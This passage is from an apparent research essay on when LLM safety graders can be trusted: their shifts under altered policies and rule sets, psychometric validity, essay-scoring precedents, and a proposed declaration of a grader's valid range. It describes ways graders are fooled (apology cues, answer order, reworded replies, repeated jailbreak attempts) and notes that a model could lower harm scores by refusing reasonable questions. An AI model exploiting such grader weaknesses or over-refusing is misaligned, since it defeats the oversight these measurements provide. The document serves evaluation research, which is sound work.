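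These results should apply only partly to safety. They concern trained graders, not general-purpose models with a rubric, and detecting a wrong step in a proof is a different task from detecting a harmful instruction. A better model's maths errors are probably harder to spot, but its instructions for a crime are not obviously harder to recognise. Singh and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models or training methods in the size of the drop on new answers, and recommend measuring it separately for each grader.

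### New facts and altered definitions of harm

The text can also stay the same while the information or the policy given to the grader changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested both kinds of change on 13 graders, three of them built specifically for safety.

The test of new information used 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which is near the end of the training data for most of the graders. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the graders' F1 score by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did no notable harm. With the explanations, some cheaper models did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Explanations did not consistently help on a second set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the graders already knew the regional terms. A gap in a grader's knowledge is therefore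 fairly easy to fix once someone notices it.

The graders were much less reliable when the definitions changed. The ordinary policy calls a request unsafe if it is a severe case in one of five categories, such as self-harm or sexual content. One variant made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. A stricter variant made any mention of a category unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources counted as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5% on average.

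Leaving the ordinary policy out of the prompt changed the graders' accuracy on it by at most 0.02. A good validation score under a conventional policy is therefore poor evidence that the grader is applying the written policy, since the grader may have learned to give the same verdicts in training.

The graders could follow unusual instructions in other settings. When the researchers defined only mentions of ball sports as unsafe and used texts about sports and school subjects, most graders were more than 95% accurate. Renaming "safe" and "unsafe" as categories 1 and 2 also more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the altered safety policies. These results suggest that the graders struggle with the altered policies because they conflict with what the models learned about safety in training.

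However, the renaming is not a dependable fix, because changing more verdicts does not always make the grader more accurate. For prompts under the self-harm and sexual content variant, the renaming raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 57.5% to 68.1%. For prompts graded with their replies under the stricter variant, it lowered balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%.

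Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, got a seemingly different result. They had four inexpensive models grade records of AI agents' actions and varied only the policy. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy flipped 32–71% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. The choice of cases may partly explain the difference. They drew half of their main sample from cases where strict and lenient human labels disagree, which make up only about 10% of the source benchmark. They also measured mainly whether verdicts changed in the right direction, which is easier than identifying which verdicts should change.

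They also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators confirmed did not change its meaning. These rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the same prompt was rerun. For three of the four graders, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Tidying up a policy can therefore take a grader outside the conditions under which it was validated.

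### One rule or many

A policy usually contains more than one rule, and a grader may interpret a rule differently when it appears alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Six graders judged 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, once with each rule alone and once with the full set.

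A grader can reach different verdicts on the same exchange depending on whether it is given one rule or the full set. In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. In another exchange, published on the project page of Liao and colleagues, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks about taking over from a drunker driver, and the AI urges the user to do so. GPT-OSS-120B judged this to be encouragement of illicit behaviour when given only the rule against it, but not when given the full set.

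To count such cases, the researchers coded a verdict of "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. If breaking any one rule breaks the set, the verdict on the whole set $C$ for an exchange $s$ should equal the highest verdict on any single rule $c_i$. The grader is inconsistent when

$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_i Y_{c_i}(s)$$

Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. When the graders had to write out a verdict on every rule before giving the overall one, the two almost always matched, so the rise was not simply due to graders combining their verdicts badly. Their reading of individual rules also changed. Depending on the grader, 65–79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts inside the set, almost all of them more lenient. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being warm or concise, but some concerned rules at the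 Model Spec's highest level of authority, including the one on preventing imminent real-world harm.

Part of the growth with the number of rules may be arithmetic, because false alarms add up over many rules just as they do over repeated attack attempts. If each rule has an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false violation is about 2% with two rules and 44% with 57, even if the grader reads every rule the same way in both settings. This accumulation can't explain the leniency on individual rules, because that comparison concerns the same rule each time, but it does mean that the single-rule verdicts aren't automatically correct. The study shows that validating a grader one rule at a time doesn't carry over to the full set, but it can't show which procedure is more accurate because it has no human labels.

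Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the graders more consistent and two less consistent. Restoring the Model Spec's ranking of rules by authority also helped three and hurt two, though not exactly the same ones. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 31B for giving overall verdicts that matched its earlier single-rule verdicts, which cut its inconsistency on new exchanges from 71% to 38%. Automatically rewriting the rules, for example to state which ones take priority, also helped. A grader needs to be validated again after either training or a rule rewrite.

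### Would stronger graders make declared ranges unnecessary?

Many of the graders in these experiments are small or several years old. If more capable models handled new styles, topics and policies without trouble, developers would have little reason to record where a grader had been checked. Weng and colleagues also tested a much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have removed the problem on their test, since rewording the policy flipped no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. They object that 31% of its flips were still unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on clear cases under equivalent policies. That figure is a share of the flips, not of all verdicts, and random variation between runs could account for it.

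In *Safer or Luckier?*, larger models in most families agreed with people more often than smaller ones did, but whether they were harder to mislead depended on the cue. The table gives the absolute change in a model's win rate, in percentage points, for the larger and smaller grader in each pair.

| Pair of graders | Apology: larger | Apology: smaller | Order: larger | Order: smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
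| Llama 3 70B and 8B | 6 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Command R Plus and Command R | 1 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Mistral Large and 8x7B | 1 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | 4 | 10 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini | 13 | 12 | 15 | 23 |

The larger model resisted apologies better in four of the five pairs, but in three pairs it was more easily swayed by order. A later study outside safety, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), found a clearer benefit. Among the eight graders it compared, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed. The rate fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 12–15% for four successive MiniMax M2 releases. However, the newest of these was at the top of that range, and no release was reliably more accurate than the one before it.

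Upgrading a grader's underlying model can make it less reliable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen and Gemma models separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than their predecessors. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote a different, specific justification for each, so a user who read only the justifications might not have noticed the problem. The failure was confined to one kind of input, since the same version still told good work from bad on code reviews.

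A grader's general capability has helped least when the grading criterion changes. *Safety is Contextual* found that models with more general knowledge graded safety better on average, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two of the datasets, but models that were better at following instructions did not. Of two of the strongest general models in that study, GPT-5.2 was among the best graders at adapting to altered policies and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the worst. Specialised safety models also had mixed results. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard did poorly even with the ball-sports policy, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which was built for user-supplied policies, did not.

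The six graders in the multi-rule study are much more recent and include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both released in the second half of 2026. With the full set of rules, all six were inconsistent on at least 40% of exchanges. Liao and colleagues did not test the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may do better.

More capable graders will probably make fewer mistakes when the text is difficult, for example because it is long and technical or written in an unfamiliar style. But greater capability won't settle every disagreement about criteria. Whether the melatonin reply counts as regulated advice depends partly on how the rule's author wants the rule read alongside the other 56, and a grader can't work that out reliably if nobody has decided. A better general record also doesn't show which inputs a particular grader can handle, as the new Mistral model's opposite results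 on proposals and code reviews illustrate. The developer of a stronger grader may well be able to declare a wider range, but still has to find out how wide it should be.

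## What does the theory of testing say has to be justified?

Psychologists and educators had to decide when to trust a test score long before anyone built an automated grader. Psychometrics, their field, calls this problem validity. The field's answer has changed over the past seventy years, and the change is directly relevant to graders.

### From valid tests to supported interpretations

Early testers mostly judged a test by how well it did the job it was used for, which often meant how well its scores predicted a later outcome such as first-year grades. That approach fails for attributes such as anxiety, which have no obvious outcome to compare with the score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) called such attributes constructs. To validate a test of a construct, the tester works out what the theory of the construct predicts, such as which other measures the scores should correlate with,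 and checks those predictions, since no single correlation is conclusive.

Samuel Messick, who worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), extended this idea to validity as a whole in 1989. He counted the consequences of using a test as part of the evidence. He also argued that a test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. Safety graders have both problems. A grader that detects violent instructions but not dangerous financial advice leaves out part of harm, and one that gives higher scores to replies with an apology is scoring something irrelevant.

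Michael Kane then turned validation into a procedure. The tester writes down the claim that the scores are supposed to support, lists every inference and assumption between the scores and the claim, and looks for evidence for and against each. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On this view, the claim that a grader is valid is incomplete unless it states what the verdicts are for.

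The use that has to be justified is the one people actually make of the scores. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* criticizes most discussion for concentrating on the uses test developers intended. Actual and intended uses can differ widely. Jigsaw built Perspective API to help moderate comments, but dozens of papers have used it to grade language models.

### One safety claim, link by link

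Someone might claim that model B is safer than model A, and should replace it, because a grader flagged fewer of B's answers. In this example, each model answered the same 500 harmful requests once, and the grader flagged 60 of A's answers (12%) and 40 of B's (8%). Kane's scheme divides the reasoning from these counts to the claim into four inferences.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
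|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The verdicts follow the harm policy, with similar error rates for both models | Human labels on a sample of each model's answers, reported separately | The grader over-flags A's writing style or misses harm in B's |
| Generalisation | The gap would reappear on a rerun and with other requests of the same kind | A confidence interval, repeated runs, equal numbers of attempts | The gap is within noise, or one model had more chances to fail |
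| Extrapolation | The requests represent the harmful requests that the models will meet in use | Expert review of the requests, labelled samples of real traffic | Many of the requests are harmless, or B fails in languages the test omits |
| Decision | Fewer harmful answers is a good enough reason to replace A | The severity of each model's failures, and how often it refuses harmless requests | B's failures are rarer but worse |

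The scoring link depends most directly on the grader. If a share $\pi$ of a model's answers are harmful, the grader should on average flag

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{sens} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \pi)$$

Suppose that 5% of each model's answers are harmful and that the grader catches 90% of those from either model. If it also wrongly flagged 7.9% of A's harmless answers and 3.7% of B's, it would flag 12% of A's answers and 8% of B's overall. The difference of about four percentage points in the false positive rate would account for the whole difference in flag rates, and it might arise simply because A writes in a more alarming style.

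Ruling this out takes more labels than many validation studies collect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in false positive rates would be about ±6 percentage points with 100 labelled harmless answers from each model, and about ±3 with 400 from each.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that each produce a harmful reply half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. The grader can still be expected to label 46% of one system's replies harmful and 60% of the other's. This happens if, for example, its sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% on the first system and 90% and 70% on the second. The paper also cites a real case, in which researchers found that their graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

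For generalisation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though its size is very uncertain. Testing 10,000 requests would narrow the interval but would not remove any difference in false positive rates. As Kane pointed out, strong evidence for one part of an argument can't compensate for weakness in another.

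The two rates also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the rival had one. If a request succeeds 1% of the time on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which attack is better, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

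Extrapolation can fail because of the requests themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Models had complied with 31–52% of them without any attack. One prompt is a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. Even a grader that detects compliance perfectly would report a high rate of harm on such a set, and a model could lower that rate by refusing reasonable questions.

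Measurement alone can't justify the decision link, because someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is. A count of flagged answers gives a mild lapse the same weight as detailed help with a weapon. The people choosing between A and B may also care about how often each refuses ordinary users, which a set of harmful requests doesn't measure.

Even if a link after the second is weak, someone can still claim that people applying this policy would find fewer violations in B's answers to requests like these, provided the labels support it. This claim is narrower and needs only the first two links.

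### Does validity belong to the instrument?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that this tradition made validity far too complicated. On this view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury. Validity is then a property of the test, and whether people should use its results is a separate question.

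On the causal view, a grader is valid only if the harmfulness of the text causes its verdict. A grader that only detects apologies would be invalid, however well it agreed with human labels on an ordinary test set. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of validity. Better evidence comes from changing the harm and the style separately, as paired edits of the same text do. This is the strongest part of the causal view, because it explains how a grader can agree closely with human labels and still fail when the style changes.

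The view is harder to apply when "harmful" means "violates this policy", because the attribute then depends on a document that its owner can rewrite. In *Safety is Contextual*, the graders that largely ignored altered definitions might count as valid for the idea of harm they learned in training but invalid for the policy in the prompt.

Borsboom's definition also leaves open how far the causal connection extends. It may hold for English chat replies but not for garbled text or another language. A grader that responds to harm can still be poorly suited to a particular purpose, for example when harmful outputs are rare. People who accept the causal view would therefore still need to know a grader's range, though they might not call it a question of validity.

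Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. For graders, this suggests that the developer should show that the verdicts follow a stated policy on stated inputs, while whoever relies on the verdicts for a release or a ranking should defend that use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard Borsboom's account of what validity is and Kane's account of how to justify an inference as complementary. Kane's is the more practical basis for a declaration because someone can write down and check each of its assumptions.

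### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Testing companies have faced a similar problem since the late 1990s, when ETS began using a program called e-rater to score essays in the GMAT, a business-school admission test. E-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them with weights fitted to human scores. Like a safety classifier, it predicts a human judgment from features that usually accompany that judgment.

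Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed tests that such a program should pass before it contributes to high-stakes scores. Three of them have numerical thresholds:

- Agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, should be at least 0.70. This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, and for yes-or-no verdicts it equals ordinary kappa.
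- That agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, and within 0.10 for each subgroup of test takers.

The framework calls for evidence beyond agreement, including evidence of whether the features fit the skill being tested, whether the scores relate to other measures as expected, and how automated scoring affects decisions.

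Three of the six graders in the JailbreakBench comparison, Llama Guard 2, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, would meet both the first threshold and the overall limit on average scores. The subgroup limit is more useful for comparing models, if we treat each judged model as a subgroup. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the grader's average score is 0.08 standard deviations too low for one system and 0.20 too high for the other, so the grader would fail the subgroup limit on the second system.

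ETS also restricted what e-rater could score alone. E-rater flags essays that are off topic, very short, highly repetitive or otherwise abnormal, so that human raters can score them. In the GRE, a graduate admission test, a person also scored every essay, and a second person scored it if the first person's score and e-rater's differed too much. This saved testing programmes much of the cost of a second rater, while people still scored the essays on which e-rater was least reliable.

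Essay-scoring programs worked less well on essays written to fool them. Powers and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to try to fool e-rater, and some received much higher scores from it than from human readers, in one case by repeating the same text dozens of times. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, later helped build the Babel generator, which produces grammatical nonsense that scoring programs rated highly. ETS researchers responded with a detector for Babel essays. Such a detector catches a known form of abnormal text but may miss new forms.

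Good average agreement also hid differences between groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found that e-rater tended to score test takers from mainland China higher than human raters did, and African American test takers lower. The subgroup threshold is meant to catch such differences, but only for groups that someone has thought to compare.

Language models now mark essays too, and they show some of the old weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that an automated examiner marking written judgments for a Polish legal exam overvalued length and conventional style, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as nearly passing. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, is closer to the problem of reusing a safety grader. GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer when people had written the answers, but failed when language models had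 written them. The correlation between grader and human scores for the correctness of the legal result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The replacement test involved only five reviewers, so it gives only a rough indication, but a change in who or what wrote the answers should be enough to prompt a new check.

Agreement with human graders isn't always a firm standard either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it a 1 considered the failure to cite one legal provision decisive, while another accepted the provision as implicit. The models' scores were close to the examiners' average, but no examiner gave the answer a 5.5 or a 6. In a case like this, someone has to decide what the marking rule is before anyone measures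 a grader's agreement with people.

### Validity arguments for machine-learning benchmarks

In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) apply Kane's method to tests of language understanding and turn it into a checklist of 16 questions. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that somebody wants to make. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't. Doing well on olympiad maths problems is good evidence that a model can answer textbook algebra questions, but weak evidence that it has human-level reasoning. The further a claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs. In safety, "reviewers would find a violation in 8% of these answers" is close to a criterion, and "the model is safe" is a construct.

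Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions for several kinds of inference from benchmark scores. For example, results on a test set generalise if the data are independent of the model, are sampled independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. When other researchers used the original method to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image classification benchmark, models did 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more strongly than claims about absolute error rates.

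Updates to Perspective reshuffled HELM's toxicity ranking, so it would be risky to assume that safety rankings are as stable as ImageNet's. ImageNet also has fixed labels, so checking whether a model's answer matches one is trivial, and the chain that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe begins with generalisation. A safety benchmark usually relies on a grader to decide whether each new answer is harmful, so the scoring link, which they can largely take for granted, is the one that most needs evidence.

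Even good evidence for every link may not support the final claim. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the evidence often comes from separate studies, and distinguishes two ways they can fail to fit together. In the first, the studies leave a gap between them. One might show that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and another that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Neither shows whether the tool finds the right cases, so the final memos could still omit a controlling case one time in five. Reynolds compares the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of each study to expose such gaps.

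The second failure can occur when all of these match. For example, a test set might contain 100 harmful outputs, 70 blatant and 30 subtle. An old grader flags only the blatant ones, and a new grader flags all 100. Human reviewers confirm 98% of the blatant cases and 60% of the subtle ones, or about 91% of both graders' flags combined. Applying that average to each grader predicts that the new one will lead to 27 more confirmed cases. The real gain is 18, because all the extra flags are subtle cases, which reviewers often miss. Each study's figure is correct, but the combined average overstates the confirmation rate for the extra flags.

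Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, combines the stages of an evaluation more simply, by multiplying their validities. If task design loses 30% of the valid signal, simulated users 20% and grading 25%, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is useful for showing that errors accumulate. But it doesn't show whether the stages concern the same population or outcome, and Caban found no usable estimate for the grading stage in any of the five benchmark configurations examined. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

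Reynolds also describes avoiding a long chain by collecting evidence directly where the result will be used. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful answers can have people label a random sample of its conversations, including ones the grader passed. If harmful answers are rare, the sample has to be large. The sample supports a claim about that product over that period, and the company doesn't first have to show that the grader works on jailbreak benchmarks or that those benchmarks resemble the product's traffic.

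## What should a declaration of the range contain?

People who want to reuse a grader seldom have time to rebuild the full argument for its validity, so a declaration should let them tell whether the existing evidence covers their proposed use or whether they need new labels. Some of what the declaration should contain already appears in the forms that AI researchers fill in for their models, and regulators of chemicals and medicines have experience with the rest.

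### LLJ Cards and model cards

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) presents 45 questions, grouped into five cards, for people who use a language model as a grader. The Context card covers the application, the items to grade and the audience. The Evaluation Criteria card covers what the grader should measure, and the Prototyping card covers the trial runs. The Pipeline card records the final model and prompt, and the Evaluation card records the checks on the grader's scores.

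Several of the questions address silent reuse. Part of question 6 is whether the data now serve a new purpose. For example, researchers often treat the star ratings in customer reviews as the right answer when they test opinion summaries, although one rating can hide a mixed review. Question 16 is whether anyone has validated reused criteria for the new task. For question 21, on edge cases, Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a test set that combines a random sample with hard items, such as those on which labellers disagreed. Question 32 covers the model's version, access date and sampling settings, and question 42 covers the plans for maintaining or retiring the grader.

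The cards document one evaluation for its readers. A careful researcher could answer all 45 questions and still not tell the next user whether the evidence covers Spanish or long replies, because the cards have no explicit question about which inputs and decisions the evidence does not cover.

Model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, have a place for this. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which proposes a way to generate these cards automatically, defines the "Intended Use" field as covering applications, target users, supported languages and out-of-scope uses. AllenAI's warning that its TruthfulQA grader was only for that benchmark is one such statement. But a developer can write "for research use in English" in this field without saying how many English items anyone checked.

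### Chemical toxicity: a defined domain of applicability

Chemical regulators sometimes accept a computer model's prediction, based on molecular structure, that a substance is toxic. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on conditions for this in 2004. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* call for a defined endpoint (the property to predict), an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. According to the notes to the principles, the domain must be defined because these models simplify, so they can be reliable only for some kinds of structure, property and mechanism.

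OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds a review of individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable one. The developer describes the model and its domain in a standard reporting format. Anyone who wants to rely on a prediction fills in a second form for the substance it concerns. A regulator's assessor then works through a checklist for each form and marks every element as fulfilled, not fulfilled, not documented or not applicable. Missing documentation counts as high uncertainty unless someone gives a valid justification.

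The assessor also has to decide whether the substance is inside the domain. If it is clearly outside, the assessor should disregard the prediction unless there is a special reason to use it, such as when an experiment is impossible. If the substance is near the boundary, or the description of the domain doesn't settle whether it is inside, the decision to use the prediction depends on other evidence of reliability, such as how well the model predicts similar substances. New data on similar substances can also strengthen a prediction for a substance that is formally outside.

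Some toxicity models check molecules for fragments linked to harm. According to the framework, a prediction of "no effect" from such a model may only mean that the model doesn't cover the fragment. Likewise, a grader may pass a reply because it fails to detect a new slang term for a drug.

### Medicines: a stated context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) links the evidence for a model to a particular decision. In its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the FDA asks a company to state the question it wants to answer and then the model's "context of use", meaning the model's role and scope in answering that question.

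The FDA gives two invented examples in which a model's mistake would be serious. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. In the second, a model inspects images of vials for the wrong fill volume, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The FDA rates the risk as high in the first example and medium in the second, because the second model is not the sole basis for the decision.

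The company then writes a plan for testing the model, ideally discusses it with the FDA, carries it out, and reports the results and any deviations. Riskier uses call for stricter criteria and more detail. If the evidence is not sufficient, the company can collect more, rely less on the model, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the context of use. The guidance is not binding, and Drug Discovery News still listed it as not yet final in 2026.

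Regulators have already agreed on a context of use for a tool that closely resembles a grader. AIM-NASH, made by the company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe fatty-liver disease, using a written scale that pathologists also use. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) limits the tool to phase 2 and phase 3 trials and to slides from one model of scanner. It also requires a pathologist to accept or reject each score. PathAI's original wording mentioned neither the scanner nor the pathologist's review. The EMA proposed new wording and asked for a thorough justification of any deviation from it, and PathAI accepted the new wording.

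The evidence for the statement came from comparing both the tool and individual pathologists with an expert panel. On two of the four features, the tool agreed with the panel no worse than the pathologists did, within a margin fixed in advance, and on the other two it agreed better. The EMA opinion covers only the current, locked version, and a major change may require a new qualification. During the review, medical experts renamed the disease and partly redefined it. The EMA considered whether this affected the tool's validity and accepted that it did not. The owner of a safety grader should likewise consider whether the grader is still valid after every revision of the harm policy. The FDA (2025) qualified the same tool that December, again leaving pathologists responsible for the final scores.

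### The fields of a grader's declaration

A grader's declaration can list exclusions, as model cards do, and settings and criteria, as LLJ Cards do. It can also define a domain that an outsider can apply to a new case, following the OECD, and name a decision, following the FDA. The failures of existing graders show how much detail the declaration needs.

The OECD's endpoint corresponds to the construct, which for a safety grader is the exact definition of what counts as harmful. The declaration should include the full text of the rubric, because even rearranging a policy without changing its meaning can flip verdicts. It should name the judged models, how their replies were elicited, and the topics, languages, lengths and formats in the labelled sample. It must also give the grader's exact version, prompt and sampling settings. The Japanese evaluation software is an example of what can happen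 when a developer leaves out just the temperature.

As evidence, the declaration should report who supplied the reference labels, how often they agreed, and the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, since an average can hide large differences. The FDA guidance calls for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and these intervals matter most for subgroups, which are often small. The declaration should also state the decisions the evidence supports, an expiry date, and the events that require a new check before then.

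### A declaration for an invented grader

Suppose a developer has built Grader H to detect replies that help with harmful requests. The developer had people label 1,200 replies, half of them harmful, divided equally among three topics and three judged models. The declaration might read as follows.

| Field | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Usable help with a request that harm policy 4 forbids; full policy and rubric attached | Willingness to help without usable content; any other policy |
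| Judged models | A 1.0, B 1.0, C 2.0 | Models trained on Grader H's scores |
| Elicitation | Plain or reworded requests, one reply each | Repeated attempts; automated searches for text to add |
| Topics | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | Self-harm, sexual content |
| Language and length | English, 50–600 words | Other languages; longer replies |
| Format | Prose and bulleted lists | Stories; replies that are mostly code |
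| Grader | Open model with 27 billion parameters, identified by file hash; prompt 3.2; temperature 0 | Any other version or setting |
| Labels | Two trained labellers per reply in October 2026, a third for disagreements; kappa 0.78 between the first two | Labels from another grader |
| Permitted decisions | Choosing replies for human review; comparing models A, B and C if the 95% interval for the gap in flagged replies lies wholly above 8 percentage points | Estimating how often a model causes harm; blocking users |
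| Expiry | April 30, 2027 | |
| Triggers for a new check | A change to the grader, the policy or a judged model; new verdicts on more than 2 of 100 anchor items (inputs with known correct verdicts) | |

The next table gives the error rates. Each row covers 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies. The topic rows and the model rows are two ways of dividing the same 1,200 replies.

| Subgroup | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
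|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 94% (90–97%) | 95% (91–97%) |
| Cyberattacks | 88% (83–92%) | 92% (87–95%) |
| Weapons | 80% (74–85%) | 96% (92–98%) |
| Model A | 88% (83–92%) | 95% (91–97%) |
| Model B | 87% (82–91%) | 94% (90–97%) |
| Model C | 87% (82–91%) | 94% (90–97%) |

The limit of 8 points for comparing models follows from this table. Suppose two models are equally harmful, with the same mix of topics as in the sample. If $\Delta_{sens}$ and $\Delta_{fpr}$ are the differences between the grader's sensitivities and false positive rates on the two models, the expected gap in flagged replies is

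$$\pi \, \Delta_{sens} + (1 - \pi) \, \Delta_{fpr}$$

which can't exceed the larger of the two differences, whatever the prevalence $\pi$. With these sample sizes, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity between models A and B reaches 7.5 points, and the one for the false positive rate reaches 5.5. A gap below 8 points could therefore come from the grader alone.

Three people now want to use Grader H.

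**Inside the range.** A safety team wants to flag harmful replies for people to read, from model B's replies to 2,000 new plain requests in English about fraud and cyberattacks. The replies are prose or lists of ordinary length. Every field matches the declaration, so the team can use the evaluator, but should expect it to miss roughly 6% of the harmful fraud replies and 12% of the harmful cyberattack replies.

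A researcher wants to report how often an attack that tries 100 altered copies of each request breaks model B. This use is outside the declared range, which excludes both repeated attempts and estimates of how often harm occurs. If the grader wrongly flags 6% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success 99.8% of the time even when all 100 replies are harmless.

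**Undetermined.** Another team has cyberattack replies from model B that mix prose with a few lines of code. The developer checked prose and lists and excluded replies that are mostly code, so the declaration doesn't settle whether this mix is in range. As with a substance near the edge of an OECD domain, the team needs more evidence. It could have people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in this format. If the grader caught 88 of the harmful ones, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 80% to 93%, which may be good enough for choosing what to review. The developer could then add the format to the declaration, with its own row of error rates.

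The third answer matters because no developer can list every possible input. If users assumed that any input the declaration doesn't mention is permitted, a shorter declaration would give a grader a wider range.

### Prose limits and precise limits

Software can enforce some of these entries by comparing a file hash, reading the temperature setting or counting words, and rejecting anything that doesn't match. An entry such as "English chat" is much harder to enforce. A language detector may accept a reply that is English apart from one paragraph of Korean, or one full of slang that is new to the grader, and "chat" has no agreed boundary.

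Precise limits, on the other hand, may leave out properties that affect the evaluator's accuracy. A 300-word English reply meets the limits on length and language whether it is plain advice or a news report, yet rewriting replies as news doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses. The developer of Grader H excluded stories but did not think of news reports, and a program that counts words cannot detect them.

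Chemists can measure the properties of a substance, but they don't rely on ranges alone. In one of the OECD framework's examples, a developer defines the domain by a range of physical and chemical properties and also states in words that the model is only for certain classes of organic chemicals. An assessor should disregard a prediction for a substance outside those classes even if all its measured values are in range. The framework also has a separate reliability check for factors that the developer left out of the domain definition. For graders, statistical measures of how far a new text lies from the labelled ones may eventually help determine whether the text is in range.

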